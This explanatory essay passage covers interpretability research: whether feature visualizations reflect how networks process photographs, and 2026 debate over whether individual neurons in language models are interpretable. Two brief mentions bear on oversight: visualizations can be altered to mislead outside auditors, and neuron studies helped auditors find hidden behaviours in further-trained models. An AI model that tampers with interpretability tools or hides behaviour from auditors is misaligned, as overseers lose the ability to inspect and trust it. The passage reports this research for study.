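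The team measured this with Spearman's rank correlation. For each layer, it ranked the activations that a picture produced from weakest to strongest and compared the rankings for two pictures. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. Photographs of different things also have something in common, so the team rescaled the results:

similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

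Here s_vis is the correlation between a photograph and a visualization for the same label, s_same the correlation between two photographs with the same label, and s_diff the correlation between photographs with different labels. If these were 0.32, 0.5 and 0.3 (invented values), the similarity would be 0.1. A value of 1 means a cat visualization is as similar to a cat photograph as another cat photograph is, and a value of 0 means it is no more similar than a photograph of an airplane.

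Comparing all the photographs would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the team sampled ten labels and made ten visualizations for each. The similarity was roughly 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Some rise towards the end is hard to avoid, because the search is designed to make the "cat" unit highly active.

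The visualization shows one way to activate the "cat" unit, which may not be the way photographs activate it. A viewer who recognizes a cat's ear in the visualization might therefore be wrong to conclude that ears activate the unit in photographs too. In the middle layers, where researchers believe units detect parts of objects, the network's response to the visualization was no more similar to its response to a cat than its response to an airplane was. As with non-robust features, the network may not be using the part of the picture that people recognize.

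The team also tested whether visualizations scored badly just because they are unusual pictures. It repeated the comparison with two other sets of photographs, one showing only things outside the network's 1,000 labels. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same thing in these sets were still much more similar to each other than visualizations were to photographs. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore can't explain the result, although visualizations may be much stranger to the network than any photograph.

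This is good evidence against treating a visualization as a typical input, but it covers only one network, one visualization method and output units. The measure also gives every activation in a layer equal weight, so a visualization could match a photograph on the few activations that matter most for "cat" and still score low because thousands of others differ.

A high score wouldn't prove that a visualization is trustworthy either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on images in which cows always appear on grass. Suppose one of its units detects grass, but the unit's visualization shows a realistic cow in a meadow. The network would process this picture much like a photograph of a cow, so it would pass the test, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

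### From a picture to a hypothesis

A viewer can discover the mistake about the cow by using the visualization to form hypotheses and testing them on ordinary photographs. If the unit detects cows, a cow on a beach should activate it and an empty meadow should not. If it detects grass, the results should be reversed. Because the test uses ordinary photographs, it doesn't depend on how the network handles synthetic images. The visualization is still useful because it helps the viewer choose which photographs to try.

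Geirhos and colleagues recommend this kind of use. They advise researchers to use visualizations for exploration but not confirmation, and to combine them with photographs and other methods. This advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because viewers have to think of the alternative explanation themselves, and a convincing picture of a cow gives them little reason to consider grass.

Someone with access to a network can also change its visualizations with almost no effect on its behaviour on ordinary images. The team therefore warns regulators and other outside auditors not to rely on visualizations of a network they didn't train.

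### Are real networks better behaved?

The proofs concern the worst case, and units in trained networks may be much easier to predict. People who see visualizations do predict units' behavior better than chance. This doesn't contradict the proofs, because a viewer's assumptions can happen to suit a particular unit. The proofs only imply that other possible units would have the same visualization but behave differently, and that the viewer has no guaranteed way to tell which of these units they are looking at.

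It is unclear how often training produces such misleading units. Geirhos and colleagues note that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but acknowledge that some may be much more likely than others, depending on the training data. In the proofs, a prediction method fails if it is badly wrong on even one input. Someone who mainly cares about photographs could accept a few bad mistakes on meaningless patterns.

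The team examined whether simpler units are easier for people to understand. For 84 GoogLeNet units, it started from photographs that strongly activated the unit and changed them in steps to raise the activation further. For a simple unit whose activation is a weighted sum of the pixels, the best direction for these changes would stay the same. People's predictions in an earlier experiment tended to be more accurate for units whose direction turned less over the first steps (the correlation between turning and accuracy was −0.36). The relationship weakened when the team included later steps, and a measure of how far the whole path strayed from a straight line had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.02). The team calls this very preliminary evidence, but it suggests that a unit's behaviour near real photographs is more informative than its behaviour at a maximum far from them.

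### The case for single neurons

Several researchers argued in late 2026 that real neural networks are much more orderly than most of the field had believed. Cammarata makes this case for individual neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work, had earlier helped establish the view that the essay rejects, which is that a single neuron often has several unrelated functions. The most famous example was a GoogLeNet neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

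If the neuron responds to a V shape that the cats and cars share, researchers could recognize every object in the pictures and still misunderstand the neuron because they overlooked the shape. A meaningful picture can therefore make a neuron seem either more complicated or simpler than it is. The V shape is also a hypothesis, and researchers can test it with V shapes that aren't part of a cat or a car.

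Cammarata blames the older view on weak tools and on flaws in GoogLeNet's design. Almost none of the neurons in GoogLeNet's last layer before the output units had been easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

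Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on the cutoff chosen for weak activations. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic but also responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. A description based only on its strongest activations would miss these.

Weak activations may not matter much to the network, however. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's loss, which measures its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Someone who understood only the strong activations in a model like this would understand most of what it uses to make predictions.

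Other models depend on more of their neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and allowed each the same 2.9% rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons for each token (a word or part of a word), and the largest 21.5%, compared with about 7.8% in the companion paper. Although the share fell with size, the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. A person would therefore have more to understand when following a single prediction in the larger model, even if each neuron were clear.

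### Testing descriptions on ordinary text

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether descriptions of neurons can be used to predict when they fire. AI agents studied a neuron and described what activates it. Another model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

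Such text is the verbal counterpart of a feature visualization. The prediction test adds a check on ordinary inputs, which a visualization lacks. Random text is easy to reject as an alternative, though, much like "pinwheel" for the golden blob. A judge would need a more exact description to tell a passage about the Titanic from one about another ship. The judge was also an AI model, so the 95% doesn't show how well people would do with the same descriptions.

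A feature visualization shows an input that activates a neuron, but not what the neuron adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons in language models add to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic. One neuron adds the name "John" for two subjects with little in common, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the neuron didn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, but a neuron could still respond to unrelated inputs on different occasions. A feature visualization would not reveal what those inputs have in common if the link lies in the output.

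### What the new findings would change

If most neurons have one main function, a viewer who has correctly identified it from a few strong examples can be more confident that other strong activations have the same cause. That would provide some of the knowledge about the network that the proofs require, and make studying individual neurons directly more worthwhile. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely using its neurons as using features from sparse autoencoders.

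The proofs would still hold, since they cover every function of a given kind. A unit that clearly detects one thing can also have a misleading visualization, like the grass detector whose visualization shows a cow. The late-2026 findings also don't change how differently GoogLeNet processes synthetic images and photographs, or how much the synthetic images helped people in experiments.

Some researchers doubt the larger claim. According to the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' inner workings. Neither objection shows that particular neuron descriptions are wrong, but researchers could understand many neurons individually without understanding how they work together.

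People can also find meaning where there is none. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence until it predicts the network's behavior better than an explicit alternative.

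Early practical results are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

A description that fits a neuron's activations across billions of tokens could still fail on an input unlike any of them. This matters because, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, researchers began interpretability work partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had tested.
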